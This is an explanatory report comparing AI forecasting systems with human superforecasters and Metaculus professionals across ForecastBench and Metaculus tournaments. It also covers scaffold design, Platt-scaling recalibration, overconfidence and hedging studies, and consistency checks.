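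Bastani and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the best models' scores, which were improving by about 0.016 a year, and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. By March 2026, FRI's central estimate had moved to May 2027. Part of the change came from switching to the Brier Index, because a trend that is linear on one scale is not linear on the other.

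In an FRI survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. On 29 June, an entry from Cassi AI passed the superforecasters on market questions. The entry's name includes the date 10 May, 50 days earlier, so it probably took the lead on the first day it could be ranked. On 16 July, FRI announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. It named Cassi as the top AI system overall and said that entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had also reached statistical parity.

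### Cassi AI's system

In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds described Cassi's method in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The system splits a question into smaller ones, writes search queries and collects web pages, discarding any that are old or irrelevant. Several language models, which in the January version were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, then forecast independently. Another model reads their reasoning and sets the final probability.

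For market questions, the system also compares its answer with the market price. If the two differ a lot, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. Cassi entered versions with and without this step. The step improved the score by nearly 0.01, more than half the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters at the time, so some of the system's accuracy comes from the market. Cassi does not recalibrate its forecasts, because it found that current models were already broadly well calibrated.

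xAI tied with Cassi using a much simpler method. Its team gave Grok the question, web search, search of the social network X and a tool for running Python code, then averaged eight forecasts. The tie suggests that an elaborate scaffold was not essential, although the two teams also used different models, so it doesn't show how much Cassi's scaffold added. By July, Cassi had improved the way its system gathers and organizes information but kept the same overall design.

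### What "statistically indistinguishable" means

FRI tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value is the chance that an equally accurate system would trail them by at least the observed gap through luck alone. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. All four are above 0.05, the level below which researchers usually call a gap statistically significant.

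Cassi's p-value of 0.41 is not the probability that it has caught up with superforecasters. The test found no significant gap, but a small or noisy test can miss even a large one. The xAI and Google DeepMind results are weaker evidence of parity than Cassi's. An equally accurate forecaster would fall that far behind only about one time in seven, which weakly suggests that superforecasters are still ahead.

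On the market questions, the test could miss a large gap between Cassi and the superforecasters. In Dominus' analysis, Cassi beat the platforms' forecasts by 0.0220, with a 95% interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403, and the superforecasters beat them by 0.0173, with an interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Cassi's lead was about 0.005, but a rough calculation from the two intervals puts the true difference anywhere between Cassi being 0.029 better and 0.020 worse. A deficit of 0.020 would be as large as the overall gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025, which FRI took to be more than a year of progress.

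Much of the uncertainty comes from the human data. Measuring the superforecasters' margin over the platforms to within 0.01 would take about 160 settled market questions. The 2024 round had only 90, of which 57 have settled, so there will be too few even after the rest settle.

The top scorer among hundreds of entries is also likely to have had some luck. Dominus counted 527 AI and human entries with enough settled market questions to test, and one respondent to FRI's survey warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". But luck is a poor explanation for the whole trend, because Cassi had already shared second place in January and separate teams reached similar scores with different methods.

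Early rankings have also reversed. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but by mid-April only one did. This weakens FRI's assurance in July that preliminary results were robust. By July, however, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on dataset questions, with three from the company Torchcast at the top.

FRI concluded that its results were "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance". It cautioned that the ranking could change as more questions settled and that the extrapolation from 2024 was becoming less reliable with time. The superforecaster median still ranked first in the table that FRI posted on X that day, which de Neufville (2026) reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

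### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* eight days after the announcement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, companies and charities, and would lose business if its clients believed that a cheap program was just as good. Its criticisms are still worth considering, and readers can check most of them against FRI's own documents.

Its main objection is that FRI compared improving models with a human score that had not been updated since July 2024. This is correct, and FRI lists it first among its caveats. The old score makes the comparison uncertain, but it doesn't necessarily understate the superforecasters' skill. When Dominus corrected for the different mix of easy and hard market questions in the 2024 round, the superforecasters' margin over the platforms grew by only 0.0006. If the platforms have become more accurate since 2024,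 the same margin would be harder to achieve now, and the old score would overstate the superforecasters' skill.

FRI's claim is about superforecasters as they were in 2024. They may have improved since, partly by using language models themselves, and no statistical adjustment can account for that.

Good Judgment also objects that the forecasters were "working largely alone, with minimal updating". It is right about the updating, since ForecastBench doesn't reward revising a forecast as news comes in. But it isn't clear that this hurts people more than machines, since a program can redo hundreds of forecasts every morning, far more than a team of people could.

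The first half of this claim is overstated. Karger and colleagues ran the human round over nine days, with 39 superforecasters and 20 questions each. About halfway through, they let the participants read one another's forecasts and reasoning and discuss every question. Good Judgment's earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, gives a better reason to think its forecasters could have done better. An average of eight people answered each question, whereas a client's basic order gets at least 16, plus people assigned to argue against the forecast. It is unknown how much that would have improved the score. The gains from adding forecasters shrink as the group grows, so the difference between eight and 16 may be modest.

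Some readers thought the comparison was unfair to the models. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compared a single model with the median of a group. A system could therefore be better than a typical superforecaster and still rank below the group's combined forecast. This mattered more in 2025 than it does now, since Cassi and xAI also combine many forecasts.

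The objection about the questions matters most to anyone deciding whether to use these systems. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new risks and geopolitical crises with little data. It notes that two of the market questions FRI cited were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which sports and climate databases can settle. Dominus found that about half the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which leaves a forecaster little to work out.

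FRI agrees that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, which involve looking up figures and working out how often something has happened. It considers market questions a better test of human-like judgement. AI teams also know which databases FRI uses and can build tools for them, while the superforecasters saw the questions for the first time in 2024. Such tools make a system better at forecasting riots in the Philippines but may not help it forecast a coup.

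ForecastBench also has only yes-or-no questions, but Good Judgment's clients often want a range of outcomes with probabilities and reasons. Good Judgment adds that language models are poor at writing questions. In its trials, their questions relied on data that didn't exist and had ambiguous resolution criteria.

Good Judgment offers little evidence about its clients' own questions. It says that language models have not equalled its superforecasters in client work, but it calls the sample small and gives no scores. It also cited Metaculus' report that professionals led bots "by a large margin", but Wilson's December results have since shown a lead that could be due to chance.

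### The next superforecaster round

FRI said in July that in autumn 2026 it would collect new superforecaster predictions and add new kinds of dataset questions and questions asking for a range of outcomes. It appears not to have published any results from that round by early December. In the most recent scores in Dominus' analysis, from 11 August, Cassi led the superforecasters on market questions by 76.6 to 75.6. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), published on 19 November after conversations with FRI staff, still cited the July announcement as evidence that AI now equals or beats top humans. "Equals" is a fair reading of the announcement, but FRI did not claim that AI beats them.

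If superforecasters and the best systems answer the same questions at the same time in a new round, FRI can compare them directly rather than through a chain of older models. The direct comparison in 2024 was precise enough to show that a gap of 0.026 was very unlikely to be luck. Good Judgment expects a new round to "merely reset the clock", because the human forecasts will start ageing again at once, but this underrates the value of a direct comparison.

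A new round would do little to address the objection about question types unless FRI also asked different types. Good Judgment has proposed its own contest, with questions from public and private decision-makers, continuous updating and a public scoreboard.

FRI will also have to decide whether the superforecasters may use AI. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their analysis. If FRI bans AI, it will be testing people without a tool that many of them now normally use, but if it allows AI, the human score will partly reflect the AI's work.

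## Metaculus tournaments between bots and professional forecasters

Metaculus gives people and bots the same questions at the same time, so it can compare them directly rather than through a chain of older models. The tournaments began in 2024 as the AI Benchmarking series, which Metaculus has since renamed FutureEval. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), bot makers compete for $175,000 in prizes a year, and a new $50,000 tournament starts every four months.

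### How the comparison works

In spring 2026, Metaculus opened a new question to the bots every two hours and also gave about a third of the questions, chosen at random, to its ten Pros. The Pros had three days to forecast each shared question, and the bots had the last hour and a half of that period. Metaculus scored each forecast as it stood when the question closed. It kept the Pros' tournament private and hid the bots' forecasts so that neither group could copy the other.

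Metaculus then compared the team of all ten Pros with a team of the ten bots that had the highest total scores on the questions the Pros did not answer. Picking the bots by their scores on the shared questions would have partly selected for luck on those questions. The rule may still favour the bots slightly, because Metaculus picked them from 173 using results from the same season, whereas it chose the Pros for their earlier records.

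On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. On numeric questions, such as the average price of petrol in April, each member submits a probability distribution and Metaculus averages the distributions. The head-to-head score is negative when the bots do worse than the professionals.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Probability the bots gave the actual outcome, compared with the Pros |
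|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% less |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% less |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% less |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% less |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% less |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.3% less |

The summer interval is estimated from the two-sided p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. Two equally accurate teams would show a gap at least as large as the observed one about 94% of the time. The series did not compare bots with Pros between Q2 2025 and spring 2026.

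The bots fell further behind the Pros during the first year, although they were probably improving. A simple Metaculus bot running GPT-4o came 4th of 55 in Q3 2024 and 82nd of 96 in Q2 2025. Its model had hardly changed, so the other bots had presumably improved. In its analysis of Q2 2025, Metaculus suggested two reasons for the wider gap. It had added numeric and multiple-choice questions at the start of 2025, which were hard for the bots. The Pros had also learned to work as a team, and those Metaculus asked considered this more helpful than AI tools.

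The new question types can explain only part of the decline. On yes-or-no questions alone, the bots scored −14.8 in Q2 2025, worse than in either quarter of 2024, when all the questions were yes-or-no.

### What 100 questions can show

In Q2 2025, 93 shared questions were enough to show that the Pros were better, because the gap was large, but too few to show a trend. Metaculus pointed out that the bots' true score could have been about −15 in all four of the early tournaments, and that figure falls inside all four intervals.

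The intervals for Q2 2025 and spring 2026 don't overlap, so the bots clearly gained on the Pros between those two tournaments. A change in the mix of questions doesn't explain the gain. If the Q2 2025 tournament had contained the same proportions of each question type as the spring one, the bots would have scored about −18.7, only about a point better than they did.

It is harder to tell whether the bots have now caught up. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise, so it adds little evidence that the bots match the Pros. Weighting the two seasons by their precision gives an average of about −1, with an interval from roughly −4 to 2. A score of −4 would mean that the bots gave actual outcomes 4% less probability than the Pros did, a small fraction of the 2025 gap, while a score of 2 would mean that they did slightly better.

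Metaculus would need about 830 shared questions to distinguish a gap of 1.25 points from zero, assuming that scores kept varying as much as they did in spring. Collecting that many would take more than eight seasons at its current pace, and the models would have changed many times by then.

In the spring tournament, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions but were only just ahead on average, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This can happen when one side is slightly more confident than the other. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the bots forecast 90% while the Pros forecast 95%. The Pros gain 5 points if it happens and lose 69 if it doesn't, so over many such questions they would win nine in ten and still lose about two points per question on average. Counting wins is therefore a poor way to compare forecasters, though it is unclear whether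 the Pros were overconfident in this way.

### Question types and individual rankings

The bots improved on every type of question between the two tournaments.

| Question type | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | 3.47 |

These scores are much less certain than the overall ones. The spring multiple-choice score comes from only nine questions.

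The bots' lead on numeric questions may partly reflect how people and programs enter their forecasts. Some numeric questions, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, can only have whole-number answers. Some bot makers programmed their bots to put all the probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without any better knowledge of the subject. People enter forecasts by clicking on a screen and can't easily do the same. When Metaculus discovers this on a question, it converts the question to a format that removes the advantage.

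Some other evidence suggests that bots do well with numbers. Astral Codex Ten reports that Preseen's bot beat all the human entrants in Market Pulse, a Metaculus finance competition. The essay's guess in July was that in finance bots were very slightly better than the best people, and in everything else very slightly worse.

Individual rankings have also shifted. In Q2 2025, all ten Pros finished above every bot. Nine did so in spring 2026 and only four in summer, when Pros took six of the top ten places. Some of this shift is due to luck, since the best of 274 bots was probably lucky as well as skilled.

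### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

The team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer, far below the team of the top ten. In spring, too, scores got worse as teams grew beyond ten bots, levelling off at about 50 bots.

The median of many forecasts is roughly the middle forecaster's, so it is only as good as the middle of the field. For example, if 50 strong bots have good reason to put an event at 80%, and the other 224 miss that reason and say 60%, the median is 60%. If the true probability is 80%, the median scores an average of 9 points per question lower than the strong bots.

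Many of these bots are also alike, so fewer of their errors cancel out. Metaculus itself entered more than a third of the spring bots, all running nearly the same program, some with older models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Different companies' models also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the gain from combining even strong bots.

Metaculus suggests building a team from strong bots that complement each other, instead of adding bots in order of rank. A bot that is excellent on one subject and poor on the rest would not make the top ten, but it might improve the team's forecasts on that subject.

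### The Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about 50 questions in which bots compete alongside the public. A bot's percentile among all entrants can be misleading. In spring 2026, one of the simple bots that Metaculus itself enters, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. Metaculus (2026), in a synthesis of its research on AI forecasting, also ranked the bot among the 54 entrants who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. It was 33rd there too, in the lower half of that group.

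Specialized bots have done better. Mantic's bot came fourth in the autumn 2025 Cup, and Preseen's came third in spring 2026, behind two people. In July, Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. By 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot called laertes led, followed by two people and then the bots from Cassi and Mantic. Bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who reported these standings, works with Preseen but still compared the standings to exhibition results and did not conclude that bots were as good as human forecasters.

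Luck strongly affects the results of a contest this short. In the spring tournament, head-to-head scores between the Pro and bot teams had a standard deviation of about 18 points from question to question. If scores in the Cup vary as much, a forecaster who is truly 3 points per question better than each of 20 equally good rivals would beat any particular rival over 50 questions about seven times in eight, but all 20 only about four times in ten. The real odds are probably worse, since an individual's scores vary more than a team's.

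Repeated success is better evidence of skill than a single high place. Partway through the summer Cup, two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Skill must have played a part, because so many repeats would be very unlikely by chance in such a large field. But the other six spring leaders had dropped out of the top ten, and one of Preseen's bots was 40th.

Alexander relied on both the Cup and ForecastBench for his November statement about AI and top humans, but the Cup is too short to establish that AI beats top humans.

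### What the best bots had in common

For most of the series, the choice of language model mattered more than anything built around it. In Q1 2025 a simple Metaculus bot running OpenAI's o1 won the tournament, and in Q2 another running o3 came second of 96. Few competitors had used o3 because it was expensive, so the o3 bot had a better model than most of its rivals.

By autumn 2025 that advantage had disappeared, because 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey were using a leading model. The best simple bot came 14th that season and 18th in spring 2026, when for the first time none of Metaculus' own bots reached the top ten.

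Models that reason for longer also tend to forecast better. In spring, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did, and the bot that did more scored higher in every pair. With GPT-5.1, the average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. However, all eight pairs answered the same questions, so the results are not independent. An earlier comparison, in Q2 2025, gave mixed results.

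In the surveys, bot makers described their methods, and Metaculus compared their answers with their bots' scores. Four practices stood out in autumn 2025, but the evidence for most of them has since weakened.

- **The model.** In spring 2026, using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest link with a high score, a correlation of 0.42. Nine of the ten highest-scoring respondents used it.
- **Breadth of research.** In autumn, bots that drew on more search services scored higher, with a correlation of 0.42, but in spring it was only 0.19. No single search service was reliably better than the others. Bots that scraped web pages did somewhat better in spring. Preseen's bot, for instance, read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's PDF files for a Cup question.
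- **Aggregation.** In autumn, 86% of prize winners combined several forecasts. In spring, bots that did so scored slightly worse than those that didn't, though the difference could easily be chance. A practice that nearly all good bots share can be useful without separating them from each other.
- **Capped probabilities.** Some makers don't let their bots go above or below a fixed limit. Among the autumn prize winners, those who did this tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.48. In spring the correlation was −0.03.

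Capping still has a sensible rationale. If a bot's maker limits a 99.5% forecast to 97%, the bot scores 2.5 points less when it is right and 179 more when it is wrong, so the cap raises its average score if such forecasts fail more than about 1.4% of the time. Bots make these errors because they misread a question, rely on old news or contain a bug. The maker of the open-source bot nostreambot traced an 80-point loss on one question to a units error. A bot whose maker has removed most of these faults may gain nothing from a cap, which could be why the link disappeared.

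These correlations are weak evidence. In its spring survey analysis, Metaculus tested 33 features on about 42 bots. Four had p-values below 0.05, when one or two would be expected by chance, and none was significant after a correction for the number of tests. The features also overlap. People who spend more time on their bots may also use newer models and more sources, so the survey can't show which of these helped.

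One of those four was whether a bot checked similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets, which had a correlation of 0.34 with its score. Part of such a bot's accuracy may come from the human forecasts it read.

### What a scaffold is worth

Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with scaffolds outscored a simple bot using the same model, GPT-5, by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Dividing the bots' lead by this monthly improvement gives about five and a half months to a year, and nine months is near the middle.

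The estimate may be too high, because the five best of 134 bots probably benefited from luck as well as good design. But it may understate what a scaffold adds to a bare model, since even the simple bot searches the news and combines five forecasts. Seven of the ten best bot makers in spring 2026 were hobbyists, so a useful scaffold doesn't require a company's resources.

The value of a scaffold also changes as models improve. Several people in the field told Astral Codex Ten in July that the nine-month figure was out of date and too low. By November, Alexander estimated that ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialized systems, and he expected them to match top human forecasters by the end of the year. In May, Metaculus was more cautious. It found the best plain model about 16 points behind the Pros and, extending the trend linearly, expected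 its simple bots to overtake the Pros around June 2027.

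## The AIA Forecaster and the correction of overconfident or hedged probabilities

Few developers publish tests of the separate parts of a scaffold. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) published such tests in *AIA Forecaster* for the system they built at AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater. The system's last step moves its probabilities away from 50%, because the team found that language models hedge. Other studies have found that language models are overconfident, which calls for moving probabilities toward 50% instead.

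### The stages of the system

The AIA Forecaster uses ten copies of OpenAI's o3 model, called agents, to research each question independently. Each agent searches for information, uses the results to decide what to look up next, then writes its reasoning and a probability. The agents often disagree because some miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate (how often such events usually happen).

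A supervisor agent then reads all ten sets of reasoning and looks for disagreements. It runs more searches to settle them, gives a new probability and rates its confidence in the change. If its confidence is high, the system uses the new probability. Otherwise it uses the average of the ten original probabilities. The system then recalibrates the result with Platt scaling.

The supervisor runs its own searches because a simpler design failed. A model asked to combine the ten forecasts without new information gave too much weight to outliers and scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average's 0.1140. When asked to pick the best of the ten, it scored 0.1191, no better than a single run.

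The team measured how each part changed the Brier score on 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Part | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that the agents direct | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Averaging ten runs instead of using one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor, compared with the plain average | 0.1140 | 0.1125 |
| Platt scaling | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

Search helped most, but the benefit depended on how the agent searched and on the search engine. When the agent had to write three queries in advance and couldn't follow them up, the score was 0.1174. With a weaker search engine it was 0.1217, hardly better than with no search. This may be why Karger and colleagues found in 2024 that search didn't help their models.

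The supervisor's contribution is less certain. It may add little once the forecasts are recalibrated, because Platt scaling applied to the plain average scored 0.1076, the same as the complete system. On a harder set of questions, the system scored 0.1242 without its supervisor and 0.1258 with it.

### Results against superforecasters and markets

In a backtest on those 498 questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111. On a later version of the benchmark with 602 questions, it scored 0.110 and the superforecasters 0.115. Superforecasters had answered only the July 2024 round, so the two sets must overlap, and the second result does not independently confirm the first. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.09, so luck could explain either lead.

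Without Platt scaling, the system would have scored slightly worse than the superforecasters. Alur and colleagues also recalibrated the superforecasters' forecasts, to avoid the objection that FutureSearch had raised against FiveThirtyNine. Even with the correction that suited them best, the superforecasters scored slightly worse than the system.

The harder set had 322 questions from a prediction market, covering politics, economics and technology. The system forecast each question at five dates. Market prices scored 0.111 and the system scored 0.126, but a weighted average of the two beat both.

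The team had a language model check 4,411 search results from the backtest for leaks, and it flagged 236. After checking a sample of 502 by hand, they estimated that 1.65% of all results contained information from after the forecast date. Removing every flagged result changed the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

The 1.65% estimate is probably too low. Flagged results made up about 16% of the hand-checked sample but 5% of all results, and the calculation did not adjust for this. Nine of the 421 unflagged results in the sample contained leaks. At that rate, the model would have missed about 89 leaks in the full set, while the team assumed 26. The overall share would then be about 3%, though nine leaks are too few for a precise estimate. The missed leaks would remain after the flagged results were removed.

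Leaks also help some language models more than others. When the team replaced o3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the system scored 0.108 on the market questions, better than the market. The team then found information from after the forecast date in the results of 17% of the news searches, affecting 57% of the benchmark, and rejected the score.

On 64 live markets that closed by 26 August 2025, the system scored 0.100 and the market prices 0.111, too small a difference to show which was more accurate on so few questions. Without search, the system scored 0.361, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 50%, so it must have made confident mistakes. The questions closed within days and depended on recent news, while o3's training data had ended more than a year earlier.

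### How Platt scaling works

Platt scaling works on the odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An 80% forecast has odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Platt scaling fits a straight line to the log-odds:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b

Here p is the original forecast, q is the corrected one, a is the slope and b is the shift. When the shift is zero, the formula raises the odds to the power a. For example, an 80% forecast has odds of 4. With a slope of 1.5, these become 4^1.5 = 8, so the corrected forecast is 8/9, or 89%.

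| Original forecast | After a slope of 2/3 | After a slope of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 57% | 65% |
| 80% | 72% | 89% |
| 95% | 88% | 98.8% |
| 99% | 96% | 99.9% |

A slope above 1 corrects hedging. If events that a forecaster puts at 80% happen 89% of the time, a slope of 1.5 corrects those forecasts. A slope below 1 corrects overconfidence, so if events given 89% happen only 80% of the time, the right slope is 2/3. The shift corrects a bias toward Yes or No. With a slope of 1 and a shift of −0.5, a 50% forecast becomes 38%.

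Developers usually choose the slope and shift that would have given their past forecasts the best log score. Alur and colleagues instead took a fixed slope of √3, about 1.73, from a theoretical paper on combining experts' forecasts, so that they couldn't tune it to the benchmark. This slope turns 60% into 67% and 97% into 99.8%. When they fitted the slope to a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, worse than with the fixed slope but still better than with no correction.

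Platt scaling with the wrong slope can make forecasts worse. Suppose events given 80% happen only 72% of the time. The Brier penalty for miscalibration is 0.08², or 0.0064. A developer who assumes the forecasts are hedged and applies a slope of 1.5 raises them to 89% and the penalty to about 0.029. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps forecasts in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination.

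### Do language models hedge or overclaim?

The best evidence that models hedge is that stretching the AIA Forecaster's probabilities away from 50% improved its score. The slope that would have worked best was 2.27, even higher than the one the team used. The team also quotes o3's reasoning about whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold a world record a month later. The model estimated that the record had more than a 99% chance of surviving any given week, but it lowered its forecast to 97% to allow for unknown risks. Another of the team's examples is weaker, because the model gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise, which was reasonable given a historical rate of 61%, even though the index did rise.

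Some of the hedging came from combining forecasts and would have occurred with people too. The superforecasters' median also needed stretching away from 50%, with a best slope of 1.72. When an event is almost certain, a large error can only be too low. If nine agents forecast 98% and one fails to find the main article and forecasts 50%, their average is 93%.

Metaculus found that recalibrating bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones, and neither gain was likely to be due to chance. The size of the gains doesn't show whether the bots had been hedging or overconfident. Metaculus also found that in spring 2026, bots whose makers stretched their forecasts tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.30. This could be due to chance, but it doesn't support stretching as a general rule.

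The evidence that models are overconfident is strongest when they can't search. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, which tested five models on 300 questions from the US prediction market Kalshi. The questions settled in October and November 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, and the models were given only each question and its description. The models' average confidence was 74% to 82%, but only 64% to 69% of their answers were right. When they were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time.

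Nel also reports much larger errors, probably because the prompt asked for a Yes or No answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer was Yes. A model that answered No could give its confidence in No instead. The table compares how often each model answered No with how often it put the probability of Yes below 50%, which should be about equal. The calibration gap is the average difference, without squaring, between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

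| Model | Answered No | Put Yes below 50% | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 12 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 30 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 30 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 28 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 40 points |

GPT-5.2 answered No 231 times but put Yes below 50% only once, so it was almost certainly reporting confidence in its own answer. The test therefore recorded 95% confidence in No as a 95% forecast of Yes. Nel concluded that four of the five models did worse than a forecaster who always gave the base rate of 40%, and that extra reasoning harms calibration. Neither conclusion is reliable, because both depend on these numbers. The comparison of confidence with accuracy is sounder, since it uses the model's confidence in whichever side its number favoured.

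Claude seems to have understood the prompt but was still overconfident. It gave 20 events a probability above 90%, and 14 of them happened. It gave 36 events a probability below 10%, and seven of them happened.

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, also found overconfidence when they prompted models directly for probabilities on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that settled between August 2025 and January 2026. Platt scaling reduced Claude Sonnet 4's calibration gap from 10 points to three and improved its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129.

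That correction did not carry over to other questions. When the team fitted the rule on Metaculus and Polymarket questions and applied it to 3,208 Kalshi questions, the calibration gap of the open model Qwen3-32B grew from 10 points to 15. Their version of Platt scaling fits a line to the probability instead of the log-odds, which may have affected the result. A small language model that reads both the question and the forecast, and so can correct different questions differently, reduced the gap on Kalshi to six points.

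*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in football forecasts made a day before the match. But its calibration test used the average forecast of seven model versions, and averaging can hide overconfidence in individual models.

Access to news probably explains much of the disagreement. A model that finds an announcement mostly settling the question may still forecast only 85%. Without the news, the same model may give a very high probability based on facts that changed months ago. The AIA Forecaster also averaged ten forecasts, which makes probabilities less extreme, while Nel scored single answers. Averaging can't explain all of the disagreement, because Dai and colleagues found that averaging three of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts narrowed its calibration gap by less than half a point.

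The questions and models also differed. Many ForecastBench questions ask whether a record or trend will continue, and a model that finds the current figures can often be nearly sure of the answer. Kalshi's questions were harder. Before any correction, Qwen3-32B scored 0.238 on them, not much better than always forecasting 50%.

Nobody has established what makes models hedge or become overconfident. Alur and colleagues suspect that models hedge because of training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. Nel suspects that the same training makes models overconfident, because people may prefer answers that sound sure. Neither tested the idea. Developers therefore have to test whether their own system hedges or is overconfident, using the kinds of question it will face, and check again when they change the model.

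### Rare errors near certainty

A forecaster can look well calibrated on average and still make disastrous errors when it is nearly certain. Suppose a bot gives 99.9% to 200 events and 197 of them happen. That is 98.5%, a gap of 1.4 points that would hardly show on a calibration chart.

The Brier score also barely reflects the problem. If the bot's maker capped all the bot's forecasts at 97%, its Brier score on these questions would still be 0.015. On Metaculus' log scale, the cap would raise the bot's score by about two points per question. The difference between a risk of one in a thousand and a risk of three in 200 matters a lot to someone deciding whether to insure against an event.

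Stretching makes these errors worse. The AIA Forecaster's slope turns 97% into 99.8%, which adds about 250 points to the penalty for a miss on the log scale but only 0.05 on the Brier scale. A slope that does well on Brier scores can therefore be a poor choice for a bot in a Metaculus tournament, which uses log scores. Developers can limit the damage by capping the stretched forecasts.

Testing whether a bot's near-certain forecasts are well calibrated takes a lot of data. If events given a 99% probability really happen 97% of the time, a sample of 100 such forecasts will still contain at most one miss about one time in five.

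### Forecasts that contradict each other

Calibration treats each forecast separately, so it can't detect contradictions between them. For example, FiveThirtyNine gave a 35% chance of an Iranian nuclear weapon before 2030 but a 30% chance of one before 2040. If these were prices for contracts paying $1, a trader could buy the 2040 contract for 30 cents, sell the 2030 contract for 35, and keep at least five cents whatever happened.

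Contradictions also worsen the Brier score whatever the outcome. With a forecast of 32.5% for both dates, the bot's total score on the two questions would have been better by 0.001 if Iran built a weapon before 2030 or did not build one before 2040, and by 0.051 if it built one in between.

Daniel Paleka and other researchers have developed consistency checks that test forecasters for such contradictions. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. The probability that two events both happen should equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Researchers can run these checks without waiting for outcomes, so they can already test forecasts about 2040.

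A forecaster can pass consistency checks and still be inaccurate. A bot that treats one candidate's election victory as certain, the kind of bet Paleka and colleagues describe, could give perfectly consistent answers about the following year and get most of them wrong if that candidate loses.

Recalibration can make related forecasts inconsistent. Suppose a bot gives three candidates a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of winning. Platt scaling with a slope of 1.5, applied to each candidate separately, produces 50%, 22% and 11%, which total only 83%. Developers can fix this by dividing each number by the total, but then the forecasts no longer follow the fitted rule exactly. Less obviously linked questions, such as two deadlines for the same event, need separate checks.

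### Training models on outcomes

Developers can also try to improve calibration by training the model itself. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent with themselves, points out that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can make calibration worse. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, a model gets the same reward for a wrong answer whether it is 99% sure or unsure.

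Developers can train a model to forecast by using a scoring rule as the reward. The model reads a question whose outcome the developers know, writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. A program scores the probability against the outcome and adjusts the model to make high-scoring reasoning more likely. The Brier and log scores are proper, so using either as the reward encourages honest probabilities.

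Dai and colleagues compared two such models with the models they were trained from. Turtel and colleagues trained Future-as-a-Label-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions written from news articles, using the log score as the reward. Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster-8B on Metaculus questions and about 52,000 open-ended questions, with rewards based on accuracy and the Brier score. The test questions settled after both models' training data ended.

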